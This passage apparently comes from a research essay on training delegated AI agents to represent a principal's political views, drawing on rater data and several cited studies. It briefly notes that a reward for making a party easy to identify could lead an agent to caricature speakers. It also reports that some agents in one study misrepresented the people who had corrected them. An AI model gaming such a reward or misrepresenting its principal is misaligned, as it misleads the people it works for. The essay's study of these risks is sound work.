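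A single conservative principal can't make thousands of corrections, so the developer could add ratings from other conservatives. These raters would say, as in a blind test, whether they endorse a statement and whether it is too extreme. Their ratings could teach the agent what conservatives in general accept, but the principal's own corrections would have to take priority wherever her views differ from theirs.

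Longer statements from the principal would probably help too. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) used data from 42 people who had written their opinions on abortion and rated five other statements. A small model estimated how well those statements fitted each person. Its estimates agreed better with the person's ratings when it had more of their written opinion, but the match was still fairly weak when it had the full text.

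Researchers have trained models on several related signals. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), a model judge gave the highest reward to helpful answers halfway between a left-leaning and a right-leaning example. This reward suits a chatbot meant to be balanced, but it would pull the shareholder's agent towards the middle whatever she believed. Gudiño-Rosero rewarded a model for applying majority rule, which concerns what a group decides rather than what each member thinks.

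*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a study that collected 11,615 guesses from 2,413 participants about which party a speaker in Congress belonged to. The researchers trained one model to predict such guesses and used its predictions to reward another model for writing helpful hints. With those hints, people guessed correctly 62% of the time, more than 10 points better than with hints from a prompted model. The same approach could work with endorsements in place of guesses. But rewarding a delegated agent for making a speaker's party easy to identify would be a poor choice, because caricaturing the speaker also makes the party easy to identify.

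None of these projects trained an agent on adherents' endorsements or a principal's corrections. Most evaluations of trained partisan models have not consulted adherents either. In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) trained liberal and conservative versions of two models. GPT-4 and the researchers, who knew which answers to expect, then checked the results. Anthropic's stated aim of describing each side's views in terms that side would support could serve as a training target. The closest test of principals' corrections is Fell's study of household energy, in which some agents still misrepresented the people who had corrected them.
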